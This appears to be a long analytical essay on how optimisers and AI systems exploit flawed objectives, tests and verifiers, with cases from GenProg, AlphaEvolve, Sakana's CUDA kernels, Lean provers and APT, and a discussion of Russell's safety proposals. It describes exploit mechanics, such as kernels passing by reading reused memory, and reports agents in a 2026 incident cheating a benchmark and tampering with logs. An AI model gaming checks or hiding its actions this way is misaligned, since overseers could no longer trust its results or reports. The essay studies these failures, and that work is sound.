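These patches were short, written in a common programming language, and had been public for about three years. In one earlier study, programmers answered questions about maintaining code that contained GenProg patches, and the researchers concluded that the patches were as easy to maintain as human ones. The researchers did not ask whether the patches worked, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that any of the programmers noticed that the patches were wrong.

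### Tests that the search has not seen

According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers seldom judged repair tools by what developers intended until Smith and colleagues did so in 2015. Their paper, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, used a safeguard from machine learning, with one set of tests to search for a patch and an independent set to evaluate it. A patch that passes the first set but fails the second has overfitted, meaning it fits the tests used in the search without solving the general problem.

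Researchers applied GenProg and RSRepair to a public benchmark of bugs from students' programs. The benchmark contains 998 bugs, according to *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019). The tools were unlikely to increase the share of independent tests that a program passed. When a program already passed most tests, a patch was as likely to make a passing test fail as to make a failing test pass. Patches were better when the tests used in the search covered more of the program. However, the students' own fixes also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than these beginners.

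Claire Le Goues, one of GenProg's main developers, co-wrote this paper, so the GenProg team responded to the problem partly by helping to measure it. Qi and colleagues also understood that the team knew about the errors in the benchmark and was correcting them. By the time they submitted their paper, a crash no longer counted as a pass for PHP, but the PHP tests still ran on the patched interpreter, and the libtiff tests still did not check the image.

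### Mathematical searches with leaky verifiers

GenProg changes programs at random. In many newer systems a language model proposes the changes, and ordinary code still scores the results. Nobody can trace in detail how the model arrives at a proposal, but people can read the scorer, the proposed program and its output, so they have about the same chance of spotting a loophole as with GenProg.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports using AlphaEvolve, a program-search system from Google DeepMind, on 67 mathematical problems. Most of them ask for an object that makes some quantity as large or small as possible. A mathematician writes the scorer, called a verifier, often within a few hours. AlphaEvolve's language model usually writes programs that search for the object, and each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds,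 to improve on the best object found so far.

Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some verifiers could be exploited because they checked only a finite number of points when a condition had to hold at infinitely many. For example, a verifier might test whether a function is ever negative between 0 and 1 by calculating it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function *x*(*x* − 0.1) passes because it is zero at the first two points and positive at the rest, but it is negative between 0 and 0.1.

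The clearest case was the first problem they tried. They wanted a function *f* that makes this ratio as large as possible:

min₀≤ₜ≤₁ ∫ *f*(*x*) *f*(*x* + *t*) d*x* / (∫ |*f*(*x*)| d*x*)²

Mathematicians had found a function that scores about 0.37 and had proved that none can score more than 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the verifier estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually proposed a very irregular function that exploited errors in the estimates and got an impossibly high score.

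Numerical integration evaluates a function at selected points and relies on it behaving reasonably between them. If a verifier used different points for the two integrals, a function could have narrow spikes at the points used for the upper integral and be almost zero at those used for the lower one, so its estimated score would have no limit. Georgiev and colleagues don't describe the actual functions, so this is only one way the exploit could have worked.

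The error was easy to detect without reading the function, because of the proof that no function can score more than 0.411. Any higher score had to be false. But a false score of 0.39 would have looked like a new mathematical result.

Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions, which are constant on intervals of equal width. They used such functions on several related problems and improved all the previous bounds. The restriction helps because a verifier can calculate the integrals of a step function exactly. The upper integral changes linearly with *t* between multiples of the step width. If the steps divide the range evenly, the minimum must be at one of those multiples, so checking finitely many values covers every *t*. The mathematicians don't have to foresee which irregular functions might make the estimate wrong.

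For other problems, Georgiev and colleagues kept an approximate verifier but checked the result in another way. When AlphaEvolve arranged overlapping triangles to cover as little area as possible, a geometry library calculated the area, and a separate program estimated it from many sample points. In the kissing problem, the aim is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one without overlap. Computer arithmetic involves rounding, so the verifier often can't confirm that the overlap is exactly zero. They accepted a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰, small enough for a mathematical argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. In eleven dimensions, this raised the best known number of spheres from 592 to 593.

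Reading the output has limited use for some of these problems. One of AlphaEvolve's best functions has 50,000 steps and is so irregular that it is hard even to plot. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, gives mathematicians the job of designing scorers that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

### Graphics code that was too fast

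In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, in which language models write and evolve kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The scorer came from KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. The scorer compares a kernel's output with that of a reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and measures how much faster the kernel runs. Sakana claimed its kernels could be 10 to 100 times faster. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

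*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that KernelBench ran the reference program before the new kernel, so the kernel could pick up the reference program's answer. *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes kernels that do nothing and still pass because the scorer reads reused memory. The table shows one way this can happen.

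| Step | Contents of the memory block |
|---|---|
| The reference program writes its answer | the correct answer |
| The scorer copies the answer and releases the block | the correct answer, since releasing memory doesn't erase it |
| The new kernel asks for space for its output and gets the same block | the correct answer |
| The kernel does nothing and finishes | the correct answer |
| The scorer compares the block with its copy | a perfect match |

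The kernel also records a very short run time because it does no work. Either running the new kernel first or overwriting the block before it starts would close this loophole. A programmer who read such a kernel would probably see the problem, but Sakana had published an archive of about 30,000 kernels. The extreme speed-ups gave outsiders a reason to examine particular ones.

In Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues found problems with the tasks as well as with memory. Some tasks contained redundant operations that a kernel could skip. Others had outputs so small that the scorer missed errors. If every correct output is about 0.000001 and the scorer tolerates an error of 0.00001, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Some kernels that exploited such flaws appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster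 than PyTorch. The new system's average speed-up was 3.13 across 200 tasks, but it fell to 1.49 when Lange and colleagues excluded the flawed ones.

KernelBench had also tested each task on only one input configuration. Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that varies the inputs and starting values and measures speed in several ways. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) attributes the earlier results to a missing requirement. Everyone assumed that a kernel would work for all the input shapes it was said to handle, but the scorer never tested it on shapes outside the benchmark. Smith and colleagues had measured the same fault with independent tests ten years earlier.

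Newer models still exploit these scorers. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) tests models up to GPT-5.2 on 59 KernelBench problems and uses three checks to remove false results. The simplest compares each kernel's speed with a physical limit. If a graphics processor can read 3 terabytes a second, a kernel that has to read 3 gigabytes needs at least a millisecond. The check rejects any kernel that runs more than 10 per cent faster than its limit. Like the bound of 0.411, this limit can be used to identify an impossible score without knowing how the exploit works.

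A kernel that skips only part of its work can stay within the speed limit, so a language model also reviews the code for exploits. The remaining check looks for kernels that only call existing library functions. After one attempt exploited the scorer, later attempts at the same problem tended to copy the exploit, much as offspring inherit successful tricks in an evolutionary search. The researchers therefore label inherited exploits separately from new ones and exclude both from their results.

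Using a language model as a reviewer makes part of the scorer opaque too. Lange and colleagues tuned three such reviewers, each with a set of 30 examples, to detect ordinary errors in kernels. The reviewers were right 73 to 82 per cent of the time. The team used them to choose which kernels to test on real hardware, and relied on those tests for the final decision.

### A correct proof of an easier theorem

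A formal proof covers every case, including inputs that the tests leave out. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, someone writes a theorem in a formal language and a checker verifies each step of the proof. Georgiev and colleagues used Lean for one of AlphaEvolve's constructions. Deep Think, a language-model system, wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and another system, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean. A sound checker rejects any invalid step, so it doesn't matter that nobody can see how these systems arrived at the proof.

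But the checker only establishes that the proof fits the formal statement. If that statement differs from the theorem its author had in mind, a prover may prove something easier instead. A small difference can be enough. When Lean subtracts 5 from 3 in the natural numbers, the result is 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. In ordinary arithmetic, no two different numbers have a difference of 0, but under Lean's rule 3 and 5 do. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the checker accepts the proof just as the sorting test accepted an empty list.

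In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, a formal statement of problem 124 from an online collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within hours Aristotle produced a proof that Lean accepted. The version it proved was much easier than the original problem, which had been open for decades.

The problem concerns distinct whole numbers *d*₁, …, *d*ᵣ, each at least 3, for which 1/(*d*₁ − 1) + … + 1/(*d*ᵣ − 1) is at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, with each power used at most once. In the harder version, the numbers have no common factor and the sum may not use small powers, such as 1. Terence Tao, a co-author of the AlphaEvolve study, explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but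 omitted a key condition in two of them.

If the sum may use 1 as a power of each number, the proof takes a few lines. Let *x* be any larger power in the list. The powers of *d*ᵢ below *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d*ᵢ − 1). Summing over all the *d*ᵢ gives at least *x* − 1. So if the powers below *x* can make every total up to their sum, including *x* extends the range without leaving a gap. Repeating this step covers every whole number. Without the 1s, the powers of *d*ᵢ below *x* are only guaranteed to add up to (*x* − *d*ᵢ)/(*d*ᵢ − 1), which is too little for the argument.

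Erdős had printed the easier question that Aristotle answered. The mistake was already in the source before anyone translated it into formal language, and Aristotle didn't exploit a fault in Lean. Mathematicians could read the statement in a minute, and it follows easily from a known result called Brown's criterion, but according to Tao, nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the proof.

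## At which stages readable components helped across the cases

Readable components might help at four stages: foresight before the search runs, detection when someone looks at the result, diagnosis of the cause, and repair. Mathematicians could explain what was wrong with the printed version of Erdős's problem only after Aristotle had proved it. The table compares nine cases.

| Case | Fault in the specification | Foreseen? | How people noticed | How they explained it | Did the first patch hold? |
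|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dantzig's diet | Wrong data entry, then a poor measure of fullness | No | Read the menu | Looked up vinegar in the data | For vinegar, but bouillon came next |
| Wildlife planner | Goal omitted the animals | Yes, by design | Built the example to show it | Knew the cause already | No, all three places stayed out of reach |
| Package installer | Request omitted the desktop | Not by the user | The desktop was gone | Compared version requirements | Partly, an upgrade removed a desktop in 2023 |
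| Maze robot | Rule holds if its assumption fails | The type of fault, yes | Examined the robot's moves | Followed the logic of the rule | Yes, but it was a general fix with a known gap |
| Playfun in Tetris | Inferred score probably rewarded passing time | No | Watched the game | Made an informed guess | No patch reported |
| Checkerboards | Model overstated stiffness at corners | No | Saw patterns in the designs | Analysed the element's formula | Better elements only partly, the filter yes |
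| Krčah's jumpers | Height measure rewarded towers | No | Watched the creatures | Watched the creatures | No, falling poles came next |
| Ofria's organisms | Test always used the same inputs | No | Saw copying rates rise | Examined the test's inputs | No, rates still rose |
| GenProg | Tests accepted wrong output | No | Read the programs, reran the tests | Read the tests and scripts | Not for two bugs, which needed more tests |

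### What the record leaves out

People know about these cases because somebody noticed the loophole and described it. Nobody has counted the searches that went well, and unnoticed loopholes can't be listed. Lehman and colleagues believe the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. They give no figure but suggest a survey to measure how often surprises happen, though it would still miss any loophole that researchers mistook for a success.

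This bias affects the columns differently. Foresight is probably more common than the table suggests, because a researcher who closes a loophole before the first run has no failure to report. Sims did this when he gave more weight to swimming speeds late in the test, and readers know about it only because he described his scoring rule. Detection and diagnosis probably succeed less often than the table suggests, because undetected loopholes can't appear in it and unexplained ones are less likely to be reported.

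GenProg is the only case in the table with something like a full count, because Qi and colleagues checked every repair its developers had reported. Most of the patches that actually passed the tests were wrong. One benchmark isn't enough to estimate a rate for planners or diets, but it is a reason to expect some unnoticed loopholes elsewhere.

The wildlife domain is limited in a different way, because Klassen and colleagues designed it to illustrate a fault they already knew about. Majumdar and colleagues probably chose their maze for the same reason. Both examples show that the fault can occur, but neither tests whether someone doing ordinary work would have foreseen it.

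### Foresight

In the other seven cases, there is no record of anyone predicting the loophole from the specification. The closest predictions on record were of a type of fault. Sims expected his creatures to exploit any energy leak in the simulator, but he could not predict where the leaks were. Nine years before the maze paper, Klein and Pnueli published a test for assumptions that a system can falsify. Such predictions are useful, and Klein and Pnueli's depends on a readable specification because their test works on the formula.

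Close reading does find faults. Dantzig recalls a passage in which Stigler asks when an apple is an apple, since 100 grams may contain from 2.0 to 20.8 units of vitamin C, depending on the variety. Storage and cooking add further doubt, so Stigler knew his figures were unreliable before he computed any diet. But his table had 693 of them, covering 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements, and a reader may suspect many without knowing which ones the cheapest diet will depend on.

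Lehman and colleagues write that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, although even they sometimes get comical results when they first try a new simulation. They advise researchers to think like an adversary and look for ways to exploit each design decision.

People can also miss a flaw in a system they have known for years. Lehman and colleagues describe a team at the University of Freiburg that used an evolutionary algorithm to train a neural network to play the Atari game *Q\*bert*. The network found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without advancing to the next, and then kept gaining points. The best known score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had played the game for decades, and even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

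### Detection

People usually detected these loopholes by looking at the solution or watching what it did. Nobody in the table's cases detected one by reading the objective or the model. The score was little help, since a loophole solution scores well by definition. Ofria, however, noticed his loophole when a number he expected to stay constant changed.

The length of a search can also be useful evidence. In 1996 Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving networks to control a simulated robot arm, and Lehman and colleagues report that evolution suddenly took five times as long. When the researchers watched the arm, they found that a change to the simulator had disabled its main motor. The arm was turning its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round. The slow search gave the researchers a reason to look, but they had to watch the arm move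 to understand what was happening.

This kind of detection depends more on a readable solution than on readable components, and GenProg's wrong patches showed that even a readable solution was not always enough.

Several circumstances made the best-known loopholes easy to see. Anyone could reject a menu with 500 gallons of vinegar without training. The solutions were mostly small, such as a menu or a robot's moves on six cells. Rerunning the search also took little work, and Dantzig had a new menu the next day. The 1947 diet calculation had taken about 120 man-days, so at that rate his four menus would have taken about 480.

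The observer's knowledge of the subject also mattered. The engineers who first saw checkerboards mistook an error for a discovery. Lehman and colleagues describe a student named Frénoy who made the opposite mistake. He examined simulated organisms that kept secreting a costly substance that benefited their neighbours. The genes for secretion overlapped with vital genes, so a mutation that stopped the secretion would usually have done serious damage. Frénoy had never heard of overlapping genes and thought this was an uninteresting quirk of the software. His colleagues told him at a lab meeting that real genomes have them.

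Most of these advantages would disappear with a plan of a million steps. At five seconds a step, reading it would take about 35 forty-hour weeks, and an expert who read only a small sample would probably miss an absurd step. The plan may also contain no absurd step. In the wildlife domain, each of the truck's moves was an ordinary step to the next cell, and the harm came from the route as a whole. Rerunning the search might still be easy as long as nobody had carried out the plan, but each new plan would need another inspection. Software could search a long plan for unusual quantities or unwanted changes, but only if somebody had thought of what to look for.

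A reader can miss a problem in even a short plan. In 2021 APT accurately listed the packages it would remove, and Sebastian still approved the plan. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* describes how some Linux users blamed him for ignoring the warnings, while developers began fixing their software. Launchpad's *apt 2.3.12 source package in Debian* (2021) records that the developers removed the prompt. Anyone who wants to remove an essential package must now add a special option to the command.

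A later report, Launchpad's *Apt deletes ubuntu-desktop during dist-upgrade*, describes a user whose laptop started up with a text-only screen. The log recorded that an upgrade a couple of weeks earlier, in June 2023, had removed the desktop in two seconds. The laptop had been running for a while without a restart, which is probably why the user hadn't noticed. APT normally lists removals before it makes them, so the user had probably seen the desktop on the list.

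In a 2025 case, the list of planned removals was itself wrong. Mills (2025), in *Kubuntu 24.10 do-release-upgrade and Valve's Steam install produces not booting desktop*, repeated an upgrade that had gone wrong on a computer with Steam installed. The upgrade program listed 13 removals, all of which he would have expected, and then also removed the desktop. An expert who checked every item would have approved the list because the desktop was not on it.

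### Diagnosis

Readable components helped most once there was a solution to examine, because the solution usually shows which part of the specification to check first, as the vinegar in Dantzig's diet did. Foreseeing a loophole requires checking the whole specification.

The developers who investigated the 2023 removal could trace it just as precisely. Ubuntu releases some updates gradually, so a computer may receive one update before another that it depends on. The desktop's main program, gnome-shell, needed a support package with exactly the same version number and a recent enough version of a component called mutter. This laptop could update the support package but not yet mutter. Once APT chose the new support package, the old gnome-shell no longer matched it, and the new gnome-shell couldn't be installed without the newer mutter. APT therefore removed gnome-shell, although keeping all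 the old versions would have broken nothing.

Exact explanations are possible even for evolved programs. Reviewers of a paper on Avida asked why its results fell into two groups. Lehman and colleagues report that the programs in one group had about 50 instructions, like their ancestor, and those in the other had about twice as many. The ancestor copied itself one instruction at a time and checked after each whether it had reached the end. A mutation added a second copy instruction to this loop, so the program checked only after every second instruction. A program with 51 instructions would check after the 50th and the 52nd, miss the end, and start copying itself again. It would stop after the 102nd, producing a copy twice as long as itself.

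Diagnosis sometimes took longer. Ofria needed some time to find the cause, and Díaz and Sigmund published their analysis of checkerboards seven years after topology optimization began. Murphy only guessed at the cause in the Tetris case, because he had not looked up what the memory addresses in his objective stored.

In most of these cases the cause was in the objective, the model or the tests. Engineers can often read those parts even when the search is opaque, as they could with KernelBench's scorer. A readable search procedure helps answer questions about the search itself. For example, one of Krčah's swimming creatures had a small fin on its back that served no purpose. Lehman and colleagues explain that mutations in his system could shrink a body part but never delete it, and that the fin was left over from a large block that had got in the way.

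Questions about an opaque system's reasons are much harder to settle, as investigators found after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The evaluation group METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, a safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators had to infer the agents' motives from records of what they did and wrote. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they concluded that the agents wanted to understand how the scorer worked, and found that 7 per cent of the transcripts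 they examined were spoofed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says OpenAI's own report gave a different motive, stealing the benchmark's solutions. Such a disagreement can't arise over Dantzig's program, because anyone can calculate how much each food added to the score.

### Repair

Patches aimed at a single loophole often did not last, even when the diagnosis was correct, as with Dantzig's menus and Krčah's jumpers. The repairs that lasted, such as Sims's settling period and Ofria's final rule, removed something that many loophole solutions had in common.

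APT's developers have used both kinds of repair. The 2021 patch covers only packages marked as essential or protected, and gnome-shell presumably had no such mark in 2023. After the 2023 incident, the developers made a more general repair. APT now plans an upgrade as if every update were available, then holds back the updates the computer is not yet allowed to install and anything that would otherwise break. The developers added a small test that reproduces the fault. They also warned that the change might bring back an older problem in which complicated upgrades failed altogether, though they thought this unlikely.

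A readable search procedure helped most with two of the general fixes, Sigmund's filter and non-conflictingness, because both change the procedure itself. Most of the other repairs changed an objective, a model or a test, which people can also do when the search is opaque.

Non-conflictingness can also serve as a separate check. Majumdar and colleagues note that a branching-time logic formula can express it for a single assumption. A model checker can therefore test any finite controller for it, including one that another tool produced.

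A general fix can still protect the wrong thing. Klassen and colleagues minimised the number of changed facts in the wildlife domain, which reduced it from 17 to 13, but the animals still couldn't reach any of the three places.

These fixes can also become slow as the model grows. In one of Klassen and colleagues' storage problems, ordinary planning took 0.4 seconds, while planning that protected other agents' plans took about 7 seconds, including the time to rewrite the problem. When they tripled the number of objects by adding irrelevant ones, ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds, but the protected version took about 210. Part of the increase came from a simple rewriting method that they thought future work could improve.

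## Whether understood components make an AI system safe when its objective is wrong

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that people should build AI from components they understand, and that a machine with a wrong objective is dangerous. Such components would help people predict what a system will do, but it is less obvious that they would help when the system does exactly what a wrong objective requires.

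### Russell's two arguments

Russell writes in the slides *Safe AI* that black-box AI, "if it works at all", is unlikely to support the assurance and transparency that people need. He told CNN in 2023 that publishing a language model's trillion or so parameters would not help, because nobody, including the company that made it, understands how the model works.

His alternative is well-founded AI. Engineers would write the system in a formal language that gives every part a precise meaning, and derive the properties of the whole from its parts and how they fit together. The system would run on verified software, and hardware would block any program without a safety certificate.

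One slide shows a short program in such a language. It describes a website where dishonest people create many logins that recommend one another. About 95 per cent of people are honest and have one login each. A dishonest person typically has about a hundred logins, and when two of them do business, one recommends the other 99 per cent of the time. A computer can use this model to infer from the recommendations which logins probably share an owner.

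Anyone who knows the language can check these assumptions. But suppose the website's managers ask a planner to remove as many fake logins as possible and forget to penalise removing honest ones. Removing every login is then an optimal plan, even if the model of the users is perfect.

The best argument for understood components comes from older branches of engineering. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Russell co-wrote, reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. However, everybody already agreed that a bridge should stay up, and the theory gave engineers the understanding of structures they had lacked. But Dantzig fully understood the simplex method and still chose a poor measure of fullness.

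Russell's other argument applies to both readable and opaque systems. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an interview about his book *Human Compatible*, he says the trouble starts when a machine is certain about its objective, because it then carries out the best plan for that objective whatever anyone says. The interviewer's summary of the book includes search programs that look for a goal state and controllers that minimise a cost function. Russell's example for CNN was a navigation app, which does no learning.

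In his slides, Russell treats unreadable components and wrong objectives as separate problems, and states that with incomplete or incorrect objectives, better AI leads to worse outcomes. He does not claim that readable components would correct a wrong objective. The description of his research project in Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell* comes closest to such a claim. It proposes probabilistic programming, component-based design and formal verification as a route to "provably safe" general-purpose AI, and doesn't mention objectives. But a proof of safety requires a formal statement of what counts as safe, and that statement can be wrong too.

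### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Russell cites a mathematical result to support the claim linking better AI to worse outcomes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who values *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, although limited resources prevent all of them from increasing indefinitely. The person gives a robot a proxy, a stand-in for the true objective, that covers only some of the attributes. The robot then gradually changes the world until the proxy reaches its maximum.

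In a simple example, a robot divides 10 units between *x* and *y*, starting from 2 units of *x* and 8 of *y*. The person's true utility is ln *x* + ln *y*, but the robot's proxy is only ln *x*.

| *x* | *y* | Proxy, ln *x* | True utility, ln *x* + ln *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

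Moving the first three units raises the person's true utility, which peaks at an even split. Someone who watched only this stage would conclude that the proxy worked well. After that, true utility falls without limit as *y* approaches zero. The last step in the table raises the proxy by only 0.01 but lowers true utility by 4.6.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives the conditions for this kind of collapse. For every utility level *u*, the set of possible states with a true utility of at least *u* must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, a big enough change in any direction must lead to something either impossible or unwanted. If this holds and the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimizing any continuous, increasing proxy that leaves out that attribute eventually pushes true utility down to *u* or below, however low *u* is.

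Both conditions matter. If *y* could not fall below 1, the robot would stop at 9 units of *x*, with a true utility of 2.20, which is worse than at the start but not disastrous. Dantzig's limits on bouillon and bran worked in a similar way. If the true utility were *x* + *y*, the first condition would fail, and leaving out *y* would do no harm because every division of the 10 units would be equally good.

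The theorem doesn't depend on how the robot works. It holds for a neural network, a linear program or a person working by hand, provided each optimizes the proxy fully. Transparency can help only if a person reads the proxy, notices that *y* is missing and adds it. This is easy in the illustration, but for a real purpose nobody has a complete list of attributes to compare with the proxy, so a reader has to think of the missing one unprompted, as with the thickness of the evolved lens.

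This result applies to objectives that omit something. It does not explain the checkerboards, where the objective was reasonable but the model was wrong, or the maze robot, which exploited the logic of its specification.

### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimize

A designer might hope to avoid the problem with a proxy that is simpler than the true objective but never conflicts with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study when this is possible. They consider policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and write *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

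*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement under one reward function and makes things worse under the other.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic, this proxy reward is hackable, because the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both of the other rooms. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. Any improvement in the proxy then adds at least 1 point, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1, so the owner is never worse off.

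This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. If it cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, it earns 0.6 points on average on both the proxy and the true reward. If it always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic with probability 0.5, it averages 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward. The robot chooses the first policy because that policy scores higher on the proxy, even though it is much worse for the owner.

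Skalse and colleagues prove that if two reward functions are unhackable on a set of policies, and neither gives every policy the same value, then they rank all the policies in the set identically. Unhackable means that no switch from one policy to another raises the expected return under one reward function while lowering it under the other. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and sets of policies that contain an open set, roughly a policy together with all small variations on it. Under these conditions, an unhackable proxy can't be a simplification of the true reward. The result still holds when only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy are considered, because that set also contains an open set.

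The same geometry applies to Dantzig's diet program, which chose amounts of food rather than policies. It could vary each amount continuously, and it scored a menu by a weighted sum. Unless two such sums are proportional, some small change to a menu raises one and lowers the other.

A symbolic planner that chooses among finitely many plans is in a better position. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in their behaviour, the true reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. But finding this proxy requires knowing how the policies rank under the true reward, which usually nobody has written down.

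Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even if no realistic search would find the harmful policy. They cite experiments with deliberately imperfect proxies in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

A looser definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares the result with what people already have. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents it as applying to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some existing reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the best policy for it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is closer to what most users want to know. Dantzig would have accepted an imperfect menu that beat his usual meals, but the vinegar menu was worse than those meals, so it fails this test too.

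### Auditing the objective

One reply to these theorems is that people can correct a wrong objective. If it is written in a formal language, they can inspect it, argue about it and run automatic checks on it before the search starts. A vacuity check, for example, would have caught the flaw in the maze robot's objective. Dalrymple and colleagues add that regulators and outside observers could examine a written safety specification, which they can't do if the standard is hidden in a company's training procedure.

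In the earlier cases, people seldom found the loophole in advance by reading the objective. Automatic checks did better, but only for faults that somebody had already defined. A vacuity check would not have flagged the bouillon cubes in Dantzig's diet, because his formula for fullness was meaningful.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to criticise specifications and to find cases where two candidate specifications differ. This could reduce the need for people to imagine loopholes on their own. In GenProg's sorting task, one specification might require only that the output be in order, while another also requires it to contain the original numbers. A program comparing the two could find almost immediately that an empty list satisfies only the first. The method depends on somebody proposing the second specification, or at least recognising which answer is right when the two disagree.

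### A machine that does not know its objective

Russell proposes that we stop giving machines fixed objectives. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a payoff, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a range of possible payoffs and learns from the person's behaviour. According to Russell's slides, the optimal machine defers to the person, asks permission and allows itself to be switched off.

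Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the person wants it and −20 if not, and the machine assigns a probability of *p* = 0.2 to the person not wanting it. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the machine asks first, and the person rejects the plan whenever it is unwanted, the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Asking is therefore worth 4 more, or 20*p* more in general.

The same formula leads to the main objection. As the machine learns, *p* shrinks, and so does the value of asking. If the time and trouble of each question reduce the payoff by 1, the machine stops asking once it calculates that *p* is below 5 per cent, even if that calculation is wrong.

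Confidence about a person's preferences does no harm if the machine has learned them correctly, but it is dangerous if the machine is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues report that most sources of data fit several different reward functions, even with unlimited data, and that many learning methods are very sensitive to their assumptions about how people behave. Ambiguous data might keep a careful machine asking questions, but a wrong assumption about behaviour can make it stop asking too early. Russell gives the example of someone who takes money from a cash machine, steps back and does it again. An observer might think the person is trying to get round the withdrawal limit, until they see a camera and realise it is a film scene. A machine that had never considered films could become more and more certain of the wrong explanation.

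Dantzig's experiment was a crude assistance game run by hand, but each time he rejected a menu, he added a limit and kept the same formula for fullness. A program that treated the formula as uncertain might have inferred from the rejected bouillon and bran that dry weight was a poor measure of fullness.

Uncertainty about the objective does not correct errors in the model, however. Even if Feldt's search had known exactly what pilots and airports wanted, the numerical overflow would still have made its evolved programs appear to brake gently. Asking a person also helps only if that person can judge the answer. Sebastian, for example, gave APT permission to remove his desktop.

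Assistance games are also far from replacing today's methods. Russell told CNN that the work had moved slowly and that researchers would have to redevelop AI's theory and algorithms on the new foundation. He cited estimates that fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on it.

### Limiting side effects and search

Other researchers accept that the objective will be wrong and try to limit the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot must leave every attribute the proxy omits exactly as it was, and the proxy otherwise matches the true utility, then any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. Suppose the world starts with 2 units of *x*, 3 of *y* and 5 spare units. The robot can raise *x* to 7 without touching *y*, which raises true utility from 1.79 to 3.04, close to the maximum of 3.22. But with no spare units, the robot can't do anything.

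The rule also requires the robot to protect attributes that nobody has named. In the wildlife domain, the planner could protect the animals' goals only because Klassen and colleagues had listed them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is regular correction. The person gives the robot a proxy based on whatever matters most at the moment, watches, and replaces the proxy as priorities change. In the example with 2 units of *x* and 8 of *y*, the person would ask for *x* first and change the request when the two were equal. Regular correction guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly and doesn't interfere with the corrections. If the robot may waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once.

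A linear program can go straight to an extreme solution, as Dantzig's did when it chose a menu. His corrections worked because each menu had no effect until somebody cooked it.

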